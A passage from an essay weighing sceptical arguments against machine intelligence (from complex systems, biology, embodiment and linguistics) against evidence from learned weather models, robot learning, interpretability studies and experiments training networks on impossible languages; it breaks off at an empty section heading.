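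Weather forecasting is a good test, because the atmosphere is a standard example of a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, call a forecast a "partial emulation" of the weather. Conventional forecasting programs solve physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, instead learned from 39 years of weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step forty times to make a ten-day forecast. It beat the main conventional model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GenCast, which followed in 2024, produces many possible forecasts to estimate probabilities, and it beat the Centre's equivalent system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. In February 2025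 the Centre began running its own learned model daily, alongside the conventional one.

These systems' forecasts become less accurate with each day ahead, just as conventional ones do. The systems also owe a good deal to physics, because scientists used a conventional model to fill the gaps in the historical records. But they equalled and then surpassed the best earlier method without copying the atmosphere, so "cannot be equalled" does not follow from "cannot be copied exactly".

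The forecasts also give some support to Landgrebe and Smith's worry about unfamiliar conditions. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from the training data of a learned weather model. When they tested the model on such storms, it predicted much weaker ones. It did better if its training data included strong storms from a different ocean. The model could therefore apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but it could not work out from weak storms how strong a storm can get. Such a failure could be deadly, although the remedy in this case was more varied data.

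Weather forecasting has advantages that many tasks lack, including decades of careful records and a clear score every day. Conversation is closer to the kind of task Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. They wrote in 2022 that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Rapaport doubts that ChatGPT understands anything, but thinks it arguably does what they said no network could be trained to do. ChatGPT did not need examples of every conversation, just as GraphCast did not need examples of every possible state of the atmosphere.

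People don't have adequate models of complex systems either. Simon points out that individuals cope rather badly with hurricanes and stock market crashes, and that computer models are among their best tools for dealing with hurricanes. Either rough models are good enough for people to cope, in which case a machine with rough models could cope too, or people don't really cope, in which case human intelligence doesn't require coping. Landgrebe and Smith still maintain that no machine can act in complex surroundings.

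### Living things and the uses of a screwdriver

Other sceptics start from biology. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that organisms, unlike machines, make and maintain themselves. A bacterium's enzymes help build the membrane that holds them together, and if this process stops, the bacterium dies. Food therefore matters to the bacterium in a way that nothing matters to a thermostat. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, concludes that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves, and that algorithms cannot.

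Roli and colleagues combine this with an argument about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to someone with a particular goal. A screwdriver, an example Kauffman has used elsewhere, can turn screws, open a tin of paint, hold a door ajar or, tied to a pole, spear a fish. Its possible uses depend on what else is at hand and what the person wants, so nobody could list them all in advance. Roli and colleagues infer that no algorithm can handle such uses, and that only organisms can discover new ones. They think general intelligence depends on this kind of improvisation, so they conclude that no ordinary computer program can fully achieve it.

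Nobody could write the list, but the conclusion does not follow, because a program does not need a list of uses if it can reason from an object's properties. A screwdriver is narrow, stiff and about twenty centimetres long, so it will fit under the lid of a paint tin and won't bend when someone pushes down on it. In the same way, nobody could list every English sentence, but a short set of grammatical rules can generate sentences that no one has ever written.

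The kind of exhaustive search that can find any proof would also find every use that anyone could describe, by printing all possible strings of letters. Almost all of these strings would be worthless, so the hard part is recognising which possibilities are worth considering. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. According to a later editorial, *Varieties of agency*, they hold that the agency of organisms arises to solve the problem of what is relevant in a situation, which algorithms do not face.

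This is a better argument, because a system that can't tell what is relevant will be useless outside a narrow setting. But it confuses where a goal comes from with what would help to achieve it. Once the goal is to stop the leak, whether a screwdriver handle fits the hole is a matter of fact, which a robot could check by trying it. The answer is the same whether the goal comes from a sailor, natural selection or a programmer. At most, the biology shows that machines do not have goals in the way that organisms do, which is a claim about mechanism.

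Psychologists test this sort of inventiveness by asking people to suggest unusual uses for everyday objects. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, although the best human answers matched or beat them. The result is only modest evidence, because the chatbots' training data probably included many such suggestions and nobody checked whether the ideas would work. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms can do nothing with open-ended uses.

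Roli and colleagues also use a mathematical riddle that pairs strings of digits with numbers. It is difficult as algebra but easy for anyone who looks at the shapes, because each number counts the closed loops in the digits. An 8 has two loops and a 6 has one. They consider such changes of perspective typical of mathematical discovery and hold that the insight involved is not algorithmic. The machine disproofs of the unit distance conjecture count against this, because they were mathematical discoveries made by computation. Roli and colleagues could reply that the machines had no real insight, but that would mean discovery does not require insight.

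The only direct reply to their paper seems to be an informal one, a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*. The commenter answers the charge that machines lack an internal organisation shaped by their history by pointing out that a language model has gigabytes of values learned in training and a record of the current conversation. This is a fair answer about memory, but it doesn't address self-maintenance. A language model does not keep itself in existence the way a bacterium does.

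Roli and colleagues concede that it may be possible to build powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities". But they rule out full AGI, which they define as including the ability to set and adjust one's own goals.

### Bodies, skills and robots

Roli and colleagues extend their conclusion to robots, so on their view a body is not enough. For other sceptics, the lack of a human body is the main problem. Dreyfus based his case on how people acquire skills. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver listens to the engine, feels the slope of the road and changes gear without thinking. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages from novice to expert, and argued that rules become less important at each one. If they were right, a programmer who questions experts and writes down their rules will capture only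 how beginners work.

That was a strong argument against the AI of the 1970s, which relied on such rules. It is much weaker against neural networks, which learn skills from examples without anyone having to write them down. The Dreyfus brothers recognised this. In 1988 they suggested that a network might need the brain's size, structure and initial connections to generalise as people do. This could well be true, but a network that generalised in a less human-like way might still drive well.

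Current versions of the argument put more weight on a person's whole situation. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke of Linköping University argues that how people perceive the world depends on their biological bodies and their place in society. AI systems and robots get some access to that world through data and sensors, but Ziemke argues in *AI and cognitive science need a divorce* that they will always have a fundamentally different perspective on it. The philosopher Anthony Chemero argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 that language models differ from human minds because they have no bodies, and that a science of the mind has to study people as embodied, social animals.

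Neither argument implies that machines will be weak. Ziemke even sees the difference as an advantage, because it lets people and machines complement each other. To argue that lacking a human body limits what machines can do, a sceptic would have to show that some important ability depends on having a body like ours. Some children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that wastes the muscles, never crawl or walk, yet their intelligence usually develops normally. This suggests that moving around is not essential to thinking. But these children have living bodies that see, hear and feel, so they are not evidence about a mind with no body at all.

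A lack of bodily experience should matter most in physical work. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that controls wheeled robots with two arms. It is built on a network trained on images and text from the web, and its further training included recordings of robots at work in about a hundred homes. The company then tested the robots in homes they had never been in, on tasks such as putting dishes in the sink and tidying a bedroom. They often succeeded, but they also made mistakes in choosing what to do next and in carrying it out. The web data helped most with unfamiliar objects, so some of what a system learns from text and images carries over to physical tasks.

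Later that year the company trained its next model through practice on real robots. The model tried tasks, received corrections from people when it went wrong, and learned which actions led to success. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour. The robots folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. These results are from 2025, so robots at the end of 2026 can do at least this much.

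Such robots are still far less dexterous than people, and a child needs much less instruction to learn where the dishes go. But the robots learned these skills through examples and practice, much as Dreyfus said people do, and they did it with grippers and wheels instead of hands and feet.

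## Arguments from linguistic theory

Many linguists object that language models do not have language in the sense that people do. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that machine learning builds a "fundamentally flawed conception of language and knowledge" into technology. They also called the chatbots of the day "marvels of machine learning" (Fortune, 2023). The two remarks are compatible, because a machine could do a great deal with words without having the system that linguists think people have.

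### Structure and strings

That system is supposed to work with structures rather than sequences of words. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the sentence "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." To turn it into a question, an English speaker moves one of the two auxiliary verbs, "doesn't" or "does", to the front. The simplest rule is to move the first one. That works for "My walrus does move", but here it produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", which is not English. The correct question is "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

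Brackets show why:

[My walrus [who doesn't sing]] does move.

The words "who doesn't sing" are part of the subject, and the auxiliary that moves is the one outside it. Linguists call this nesting of phrases hierarchical structure. A subject can be any length, so counting words is not a reliable way to find the right auxiliary.

Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, one of the best known in linguistics, is that if the data children hear fit two rules and every child picks the same one, the preference must come from the child. Young children hear plenty of simple questions, which fit both the correct rule and the first-auxiliary rule, but few questions with a clause inside the subject, which would show them that the first-auxiliary rule is wrong. Yet they seem never to adopt that rule. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children aged three to five put questions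 to a Jabba the Hutt doll, with prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The children made plenty of mistakes, but none that the first-auxiliary rule predicts.

If the telling examples really are rare, which the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed in 2002, the argument so far shows that children have an inductive bias. Chomsky also holds that this bias, which he calls universal grammar, is innate, specific to language and unique to humans, and that it strictly limits which grammars a child can consider. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) argues that learners no longer seem to need such strict limits. Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise all their training data, so theorists expected them to do that and fail on anything new. In practice they often generalise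 better than more restricted networks, apparently because training favours simple solutions without ruling out others.

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, use Chomsky's view of language to argue against language models. They hold that the human mind has a computational system that builds hierarchical structures, and that infants can build them even without relevant input. They say a language model analyses "flattened" strings of words, much as the mathematician Andrey Markov did in 1913 when he counted how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's verse. In a 2024 letter to *Nature*, quoted by Mind Matters, the same researchers had already argued that human language "yields an unbounded number of hierarchically structured expressions", while the models are probabilistic models of language data. They also hold that the models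 learn impossible languages as readily as real ones, which others have tested experimentally.

The suspicion of statistical models dates from 1957, when Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Only the first is grammatical, but probably neither had ever appeared in English, so he concluded that any statistical model would treat them as equally remote from English. His conclusion holds for a model that only counts which words have followed which. In 2000, however, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira used newspaper text to train a slightly richer model that also sorted words into classes. This model assigned the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the other.

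Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call the inference from "trained on strings" to "represents only strings" the "String Statistics Strawman". They point out that people learn language from sound waves, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only sounds. A probabilistic grammar can also be hierarchical. For example, a grammar could make a subject by writing "my walrus" nine times in ten, and otherwise by taking a subject and adding "who" and a verb phrase. This grammar gives every string a probability and can nest phrases without limit. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out whether they do anything similar.

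Ahuja and colleagues tested this by controlling the training data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on 100,000 examples. Half paired a statement with its question, and every pair fitted both the first-auxiliary rule and the hierarchical one. The other half only required the network to copy a statement, so the training data included sentences like the walrus one but never their questions. The researchers then had the networks form those questions and checked the first word. A network that had learned the first-auxiliary rule would score 0 per cent, and one that had learned the hierarchical rule would score 100. Networks trained to predict every word, as language models are, averaged about 76 per cent over five runs, and some runs reached 100.

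*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) had earlier found that transformers favoured word order over structure. Ahuja and colleagues trace the difference to the training task. The earlier networks were trained only to turn statements into questions, and in the new experiments that kind of training failed on English questions too. A network that has to predict the whole text must account for all the dependencies in it, and nested phrases may be the simplest way to do that. The networks, which averaged 76 per cent, were less consistent than Crain and Nakayama's children, and the sentences came from a tiny artificial grammar. Still, the networks had no grammar built in, and they often learned the hierarchical rule from data that did not require it.

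A network may get the right answer by a shortcut, so besides testing its behaviour, researchers change its internal state and observe what happens. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) does this with sentences in which a phrase appears far from where it belongs. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" stands for the person liked, so nothing follows "liked". The sentence "I know that the man liked him" has no such gap.

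A network represents each point in a sentence as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers took the vector **s** from a sentence with a gap and the vector **b** from the matching sentence without one. They then replaced **b** with

**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**

where **a** is a single direction among the many the vector could vary in. The formula copies over the part of **s** that lies along **a** and leaves the rest of **b** alone. If **b** is (2, 7), **s** is (5, 1) and **a** is (1, 0), the result is (5, 7). A training procedure searches for the direction that makes the network expect the sentence to end after "liked" instead of continuing with "him".

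Finding a direction that works on such pairs would prove little by itself, since the search is designed to find one. A better test is whether the direction also works on sentences of another type. Boguraev and colleagues tried seven constructions, including "It was the boy that the man liked", and found that directions learned on some of them shifted predictions in the others. The effect was much weaker on control sentences that involve no gap of this kind. The network therefore seems to process sentences that look quite different in partly the same way, as many linguists believe people do. But the directions worked better when both sentences involved people or both involved things, and they did not seem to carry over between sentences with one clause and sentences with two.

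*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to fifteen languages and four models. For example, a direction that controls whether a model predicts "is" or "are" after "The man near the cabinet" also affects the choice of verb in other languages. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. A table of which English words follow which others could not produce this result.

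Futrell and Mahowald warn that an overly flexible search can find structure that isn't there, and they accept that the models sometimes analyze sentences incorrectly. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) repeated the gap experiment on a model trained on roughly the amount of language a child encounters by the age of twelve. Any shared mechanism was more closely tied to particular words and constructions, and the model needed far more input than children, who show signs of handling such gaps at about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that human learners need biases specific to language as well as general statistical learning. Language models therefore seem able to represent more than strings, but there is good support for the claim that they learn differently from children.

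The argument from structure is mainly about mechanism. Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics" because, they say, the models cannot explain how the human mind produces language. They write that a model may quack like a duck without being one. All of this could be true of a highly capable machine. Futrell and Mahowald attribute another objection to several linguists: a neural network can approximate almost any pattern, so its success with language explains nothing about language. This objection assumes that the models do succeed. Bolhuis and colleagues also contrast the brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts that one data centre reportedly needs, but a system that uses far more energy than a brain can still be highly capable.

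Some linguists did make claims about how well machines could perform. Martin Everaert and colleagues, including Chomsky, argued in 2015 that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the right structures. Language models have since learned many such restrictions. The 2023 essay suggested that a machine might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Current models explain the sentence correctly, but the essay is probably in their training data.

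### Meaning and the octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system could master grammar without knowing what any of the words refer to. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

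The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can pass as B with vague praise, because A supplies all the meaning. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. The octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

The story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a set of pairs, each made up of an expression and something a speaker might want to communicate by using it. What speakers want to communicate is usually about the world outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn what speakers use them to communicate.

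Bender and Koller's conclusion is partly about mechanism, because they hold that the octopus does not understand even when it replies well. The bear example adds a claim about performance, and they made a more precise one in an appendix. They gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", which it failed to continue correctly, and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. In the same year OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, added two-digit numbers correctly virtually every time.

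The argument wrongly assumes that text carries no trace of the meaning it was paired with. What people say depends partly on the world, so a good enough predictor of their words can infer some facts about the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Inside the network they found a record of which player held each square. When they altered the record, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Othello is an easy case, because the moves completely determine the position, whereas no list of messages completely determines what an island is like. But the octopus could learn more from the messages on the cable than the story allows, and a model trained on much of the internet has also been trained on a great deal of text about bears, the danger that the octopus in the story cannot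 help with.

Philosophers have also questioned the definition. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a language model's words might refer in the same way, since the model learns from text from that community. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, which text can reveal. Whether the advice about the sticks would help A depends on how good it is, not on whether the octopus understood it.

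The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a different version of the argument in the magazine *Noema* in 2022, saying that language holds only a small part of what people know. Much of the rest is in images, maps, habits and bodily skills, and readers use it to fill in what a text leaves out. They conclude that no system trained on language alone will come close to human intelligence, however long it trains, though they expect such systems to be useful. Their argument is more clearly about performance than the octopus story is, because a system that lacks everyday knowledge of objects should fail at tasks that need it.

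Both versions are about learning from text alone, and the leading models no longer learn that way. Developers also train them on images, so a model can connect the word "coconut" with how a coconut looks, though not with its weight or taste. Bender and Koller accepted that adding information about the world could make some meaning learnable. They discussed computer code that includes tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input, and allowed that a learner able to interpret the tests would have part of what it needed. Developers supply much more of what a model needs when they train it by running the code it writes and rewarding what works. By its own logic, then, the argument mostly no longer applies to programming. It would also stop applying to catapults if the octopus could build them and see which ones threw a coconut.

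Futrell and Mahowald agree that there is "something off" about learning only from which words occur together, with no goals in communicating. They regard this as a shortcoming of older models, and they expect systems that act as agents, such as ones that help a user get a program working, to provide a richer setting for language. Such systems would have goals supplied by their tasks, but a critic could still object that words have meaning only when the speaker has intentions of its own. Even if that is true, it does not limit what the system can get done.

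Browning and LeCun's point that some knowledge is hard to get without watching and handling things holds up best. The robots described earlier support it to some extent, since they needed recordings and practice as well as web data. LeCun has since left Meta to found a company that aims to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He evidently thinks machines can acquire the missing knowledge, so his argument is only against one method of building AI.

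### Language is not thought

A third argument is that language models are good at language, but that this has little to do with thinking. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed the evidence from the human brain in a 2024 *Nature* article, where they argued that language is mainly a tool for communication. A set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, becomes active when people listen, read, speak or write. These areas respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, work out what a computer program does or consider what someone else believes.

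Brain damage gives stronger evidence, because it shows what people can do without these areas. Aphasia is a loss of language, most often after a stroke. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe aphasia who could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". They could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve both, and they could work through sums with brackets inside brackets, which also have a hierarchical structure. Other people who have lost nearly all their language can play chess and work out causes and effects. Conversely, some people with serious intellectual disabilities speak fluently.

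In November 2025 the writer Benjamin Riley drew on this research in *The Verge* to argue that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They imitate the communicative function of language, he wrote, and thinking is something else. Put as an argument, it runs:

1. Language models are models of language.
2. In the human brain, language is separate from thought.
3. So language models do not think, and making them bigger will not change that.

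The evidence for the second step is good, but the first two steps use "language" in different senses. In the brain research, it means the processing of words and grammar. A language model learns from text, which also records the results of arithmetic, planning, argument and gossip. To predict what follows "59 − 13 =", a model has to find the answer, which it cannot get from knowledge of grammar. The name "language model" refers to the text a network learns from, so it is little guide to what the network does with that text.

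A network can also have specialised parts. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) used the neuroscientists' method to search 18 language models for units that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. Switching off a small share of these units badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while switching off randomly chosen units did not. They also found units specialised for reasoning or for thinking about other people's minds, but only in some models. Training on text can therefore produce a rough division of labour, and the brain evidence gives no reason to think that only the language part can develop.

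The inference is weaker still for a model trained further on tasks with checkable answers, where the reward depends on correctness and not on wording. Even if this training only improves abilities the model learned from text, those abilities must already have been more than linguistic, or the training would have had nothing to improve. The machine disproofs of the unit distance conjecture are hard to explain by command of English alone.

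The brain evidence does justify a warning that fluency is poor evidence that a model can reason. People usually judge one another's intelligence partly by how well they talk, and cases of fluent speech with poor reasoning show that this can mislead them even about humans. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that a model may master the form of language without mastering its use. Researchers therefore have to test reasoning separately. The brain research supports a claim about mechanism, that fluent language and reasoning are separable. Riley's conclusion is about performance, and tests of performance could overturn it.

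The research also fits poorly with the argument from structure. Bolhuis and colleagues describe human language as a system for generating structures of thought, and Chomsky has long held that language is primarily an instrument of thinking. If they are right, a machine that has learned the hierarchical structure of language has learned something about how people think. But if Fedorenko and her colleagues are right that reasoning does not depend on grammar, a machine could handle grammar in a way completely unlike people and still reason well.

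## Experiments on which languages neural networks can learn

In their 2023 essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull made the testable claim that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is an invented one with rules that linguists think no human language follows. The three believe a child could not learn one as a mother tongue, because children are born with an inductive bias that rules it out. A neural network without such a bias should learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, so a network that has more trouble with impossible languages must have some bias that favours real ones, wherever that bias comes from.

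To test this, researchers rewrite a large body of real text according to an unnatural rule. They train one network on the original and an identical network on the rewritten version, then compare how well the two learn.

### Making an impossible language

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known set of impossible languages by altering English. They used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 breaks "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." into nine tokens, because it splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf" and counts the full stop separately.

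| Alteration | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary English | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One order for all nine-token sentences, another for all ten-token sentences, and so on | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within each block of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
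| Partial reversal | Everything after a marker, R, runs backwards | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Marker at the verb | S, for singular, comes straight after the verb | He clean S his very messy books he lf . |
| Counted marker | S comes four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

The marker S does the job of the "-s" in "cleans". Placing S right after the verb is close to what English does, so that version is the natural comparison for the version that places S by counting.

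The usual measure of how well a network has learned a language is perplexity. It is *e* raised to the average penalty over a text of *t* tokens, where the penalty for each token is the same as in training:

PPL = exp( −(1/*t*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Suppose a network gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The penalties are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. The perplexity is *e* to the power of 1.39, or about 4, which means that on average the network was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the network predicted the text better.

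Anyone who knows the rule can reverse most of the alterations and restore the English. These reversible alterations leave the amount of information in a sentence unchanged, so a perfect learner with unlimited text would reach the same perplexity on the English and the altered version. If a real learner doesn't, it has some bias toward one of them. But the random shuffle has to raise perplexity for any learner, because nine different tokens can appear in 362,880 orders and nothing in the text predicts which.

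### People learning impossible rules

The evidence that people cannot learn "impossible" languages is less direct than the name suggests. Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that it would be deeply unethical to raise a child on only an impossible language. Experimenters have mostly taught a few invented rules to adults instead.

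In the most influential of these studies, *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003), Musso, Moro and colleagues taught native German speakers some rules of Italian or Japanese, along with unreal rules that used the same vocabulary but broke principles that linguists attribute to all languages. Mitchell and Bowers describe two of the unreal rules in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020). One always put the word for "not" after the third word of the sentence, and another formed a question by reversing the word order of the whole statement.

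The learners mastered both the real and the unreal rules, though they responded faster with the real ones. But activity in Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe important for language, increased during learning only for the real rules. Bolhuis and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2003 study, take this as evidence that the brain distinguishes possible languages from impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald stress that people learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately as the real one, and at about the same rate.

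An earlier study had a different result. In 1993 Neil Smith and colleagues taught an invented language to Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages, and to a group of other adults. Nobody mastered the rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence. So adults sometimes learn counting rules and sometimes don't. When they do, they may be solving a puzzle rather than learning a language, which would explain the brain scans. But since people can learn such rules, a network's success with them does not set it apart. A sceptic has to show that the network learns them in the same way as it learns the rules of real languages, or much more easily than people do.

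### Networks learning impossible languages

Chomsky and his co-authors relied on a single experiment, by Mitchell and Bowers. It used a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, and about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. In one altered version of the text, the words after a random point in each sentence were reversed, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" became "The man whose dog apples likes barks", with a marker before "apples". In another, a random word appeared 23 times in a row before the sentence resumed. A third replaced each word after the marker with a different word, according to a fixed random list. The researchers then tested whether the network correctly predicted a singular or plural verb. It did so 79.3 per cent of the time in both ordinary English and the reversed version, 73.2 per cent with the repeated word and 75.6 per cent with the replaced vocabulary.

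None of these differences was statistically significant. But the researchers trained only a handful of networks on each version, so they could easily have missed a real difference of several points. They also tested only one rule of grammar.

Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on about 100 million words, five times for each language, and tracked perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. Ordinary English was easier than every shuffled version throughout training. The random shuffle was the hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles, and local shuffles became easier as the blocks got smaller. Reversal made less difference, and the counted markers made very little, but the networks predicted the marker more confidently when it came right after the verb than when it came four words later.

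The researchers also looked inside the networks trained on the marker languages. They copied part of a network's internal state from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, and recorded where in the network this changed the predicted marker. All the networks kept track of the subject in much the same way, though the natural version took less training. Mitchell and Bowers had found that their network used largely overlapping sets of weights (its adjustable values) for natural and unnatural sentences. Brain scans and network weights are hard to compare, but this evidence suggests that the networks treated the two kinds of rule more alike than the German speakers' brains did.

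Both studies used only English. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences into twelve languages, with about 10 million words in the English version. In eleven of the twelve, the real language had a lower average perplexity than every altered version throughout training, though some of the gaps shrank as training went on. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. No single level of perplexity separated real languages from impossible ones, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in blocks of three.

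In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) got a result much closer to Chomsky's prediction. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens in each of nine languages, including Danish and Hebrew, and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but full reversal made seven of them easier.

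Counting comparisons gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and many of the learning curves were nearly identical. One alteration only swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence. The count therefore can't rule out a preference for real languages in particular cases, but it is good evidence against a strong, general one.

Studies disagree about whether reversed English is harder for models to learn than normal English. It was slightly harder in Kallini and colleagues' experiments and slightly easier in Ziv and colleagues'. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), the average penalty was 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text, though each figure comes from a single training run. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their training settings and their way of dividing text into tokens may explain why their results differ from those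 of the earlier studies. They add that if ease of learning explained which languages exist, such choices should not be enough to reverse the result. They are right, but if the result does depend on these choices, their own finding is also less secure.

Some altered languages are merely implausible. Languages that put the verb before the object, as English does, nearly always put "in" before "the house" too. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) broke one such pattern at a time in 100 million words of English or Japanese. By the end of training, only one of the ten altered languages had a significantly higher perplexity than the original. They also gave the networks pairs of sentences that differed only in the altered word order. Over the course of training, networks learning the real language chose the right order more often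 than those learning the altered one in all ten cases. Xu and colleagues accept that some or all of this difference may come from errors made by the software that altered the text.

Yang and colleagues also found that the result depends on how learning is measured. They rearranged phrases into orders that linguists have not found in any language, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". Perplexity did not rise, probably because a rigid order is more predictable than real speech, which has exceptions like "a beautiful five days". But networks trained on two of these orders were worse at telling the right order from the wrong one in new sentences.

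### What the hard cases show

In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that the clearest differences are weak evidence of human-like biases. A random shuffle has no word order to learn. The fixed shuffle has a separate order for each sentence length, so a network has to learn many arbitrary languages instead of one, which would be harder for any learner. The networks learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Bowers and Mitchell also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a method that learns some kinds of data well must learn others badly. They therefore expect networks to have difficulty with some languages, but think that success with any impossible language shows that networks are poor models of human learning.

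Futrell and Mahowald, who helped write the 2024 study, reply that all the impossible languages in it were harder to learn than English, not just two. Both descriptions fit the results, because most of the differences were small. They also deny that a useful model must be unable to learn impossible languages, since it isn't clear that people meet that standard.

Bowers and Mitchell are right that the random shuffle would be harder for any learner. The fixed shuffle is better evidence because its rule is reversible. The networks' difficulty with it contradicts the 2023 essay's claim that they learn everything with equal ease. But it is not evidence that they have the bias Chomsky attributes to people, against rules that count words instead of following the structure of phrases. The marker languages come closer to testing for that bias, and the differences in those experiments were slight.

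Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that even those languages do not provide a comparison between impossible languages and ones based on phrases. The natural version puts the marker immediately after the verb and the unnatural version puts it four words after, so the networks may just prefer short distances. Kallini and colleagues themselves suspect that the networks' bias is related to information locality, the tendency for words that help to predict each other to be close together. People may well share this bias, because they also take in language one word at a time, but it is not specific to grammar.

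Kallini and Potts propose to turn the dispute into a research programme. Researchers would start from clear examples of possible and impossible languages and train networks on closely matched pairs. They would then work out which biases explain the results, and state exactly how each bias might correspond to something in the human mind. They would use these findings to redesign the networks to separate the two kinds of language better, and start again. For instance, many current models can recall long stretches of text almost perfectly, so a weaker memory might strengthen their bias towards connections between nearby words. This is a sensible way to use networks that are only partly like people, but it can reveal little about human minds without better evidence of what people can and can't learn.

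### How much language a learner needs

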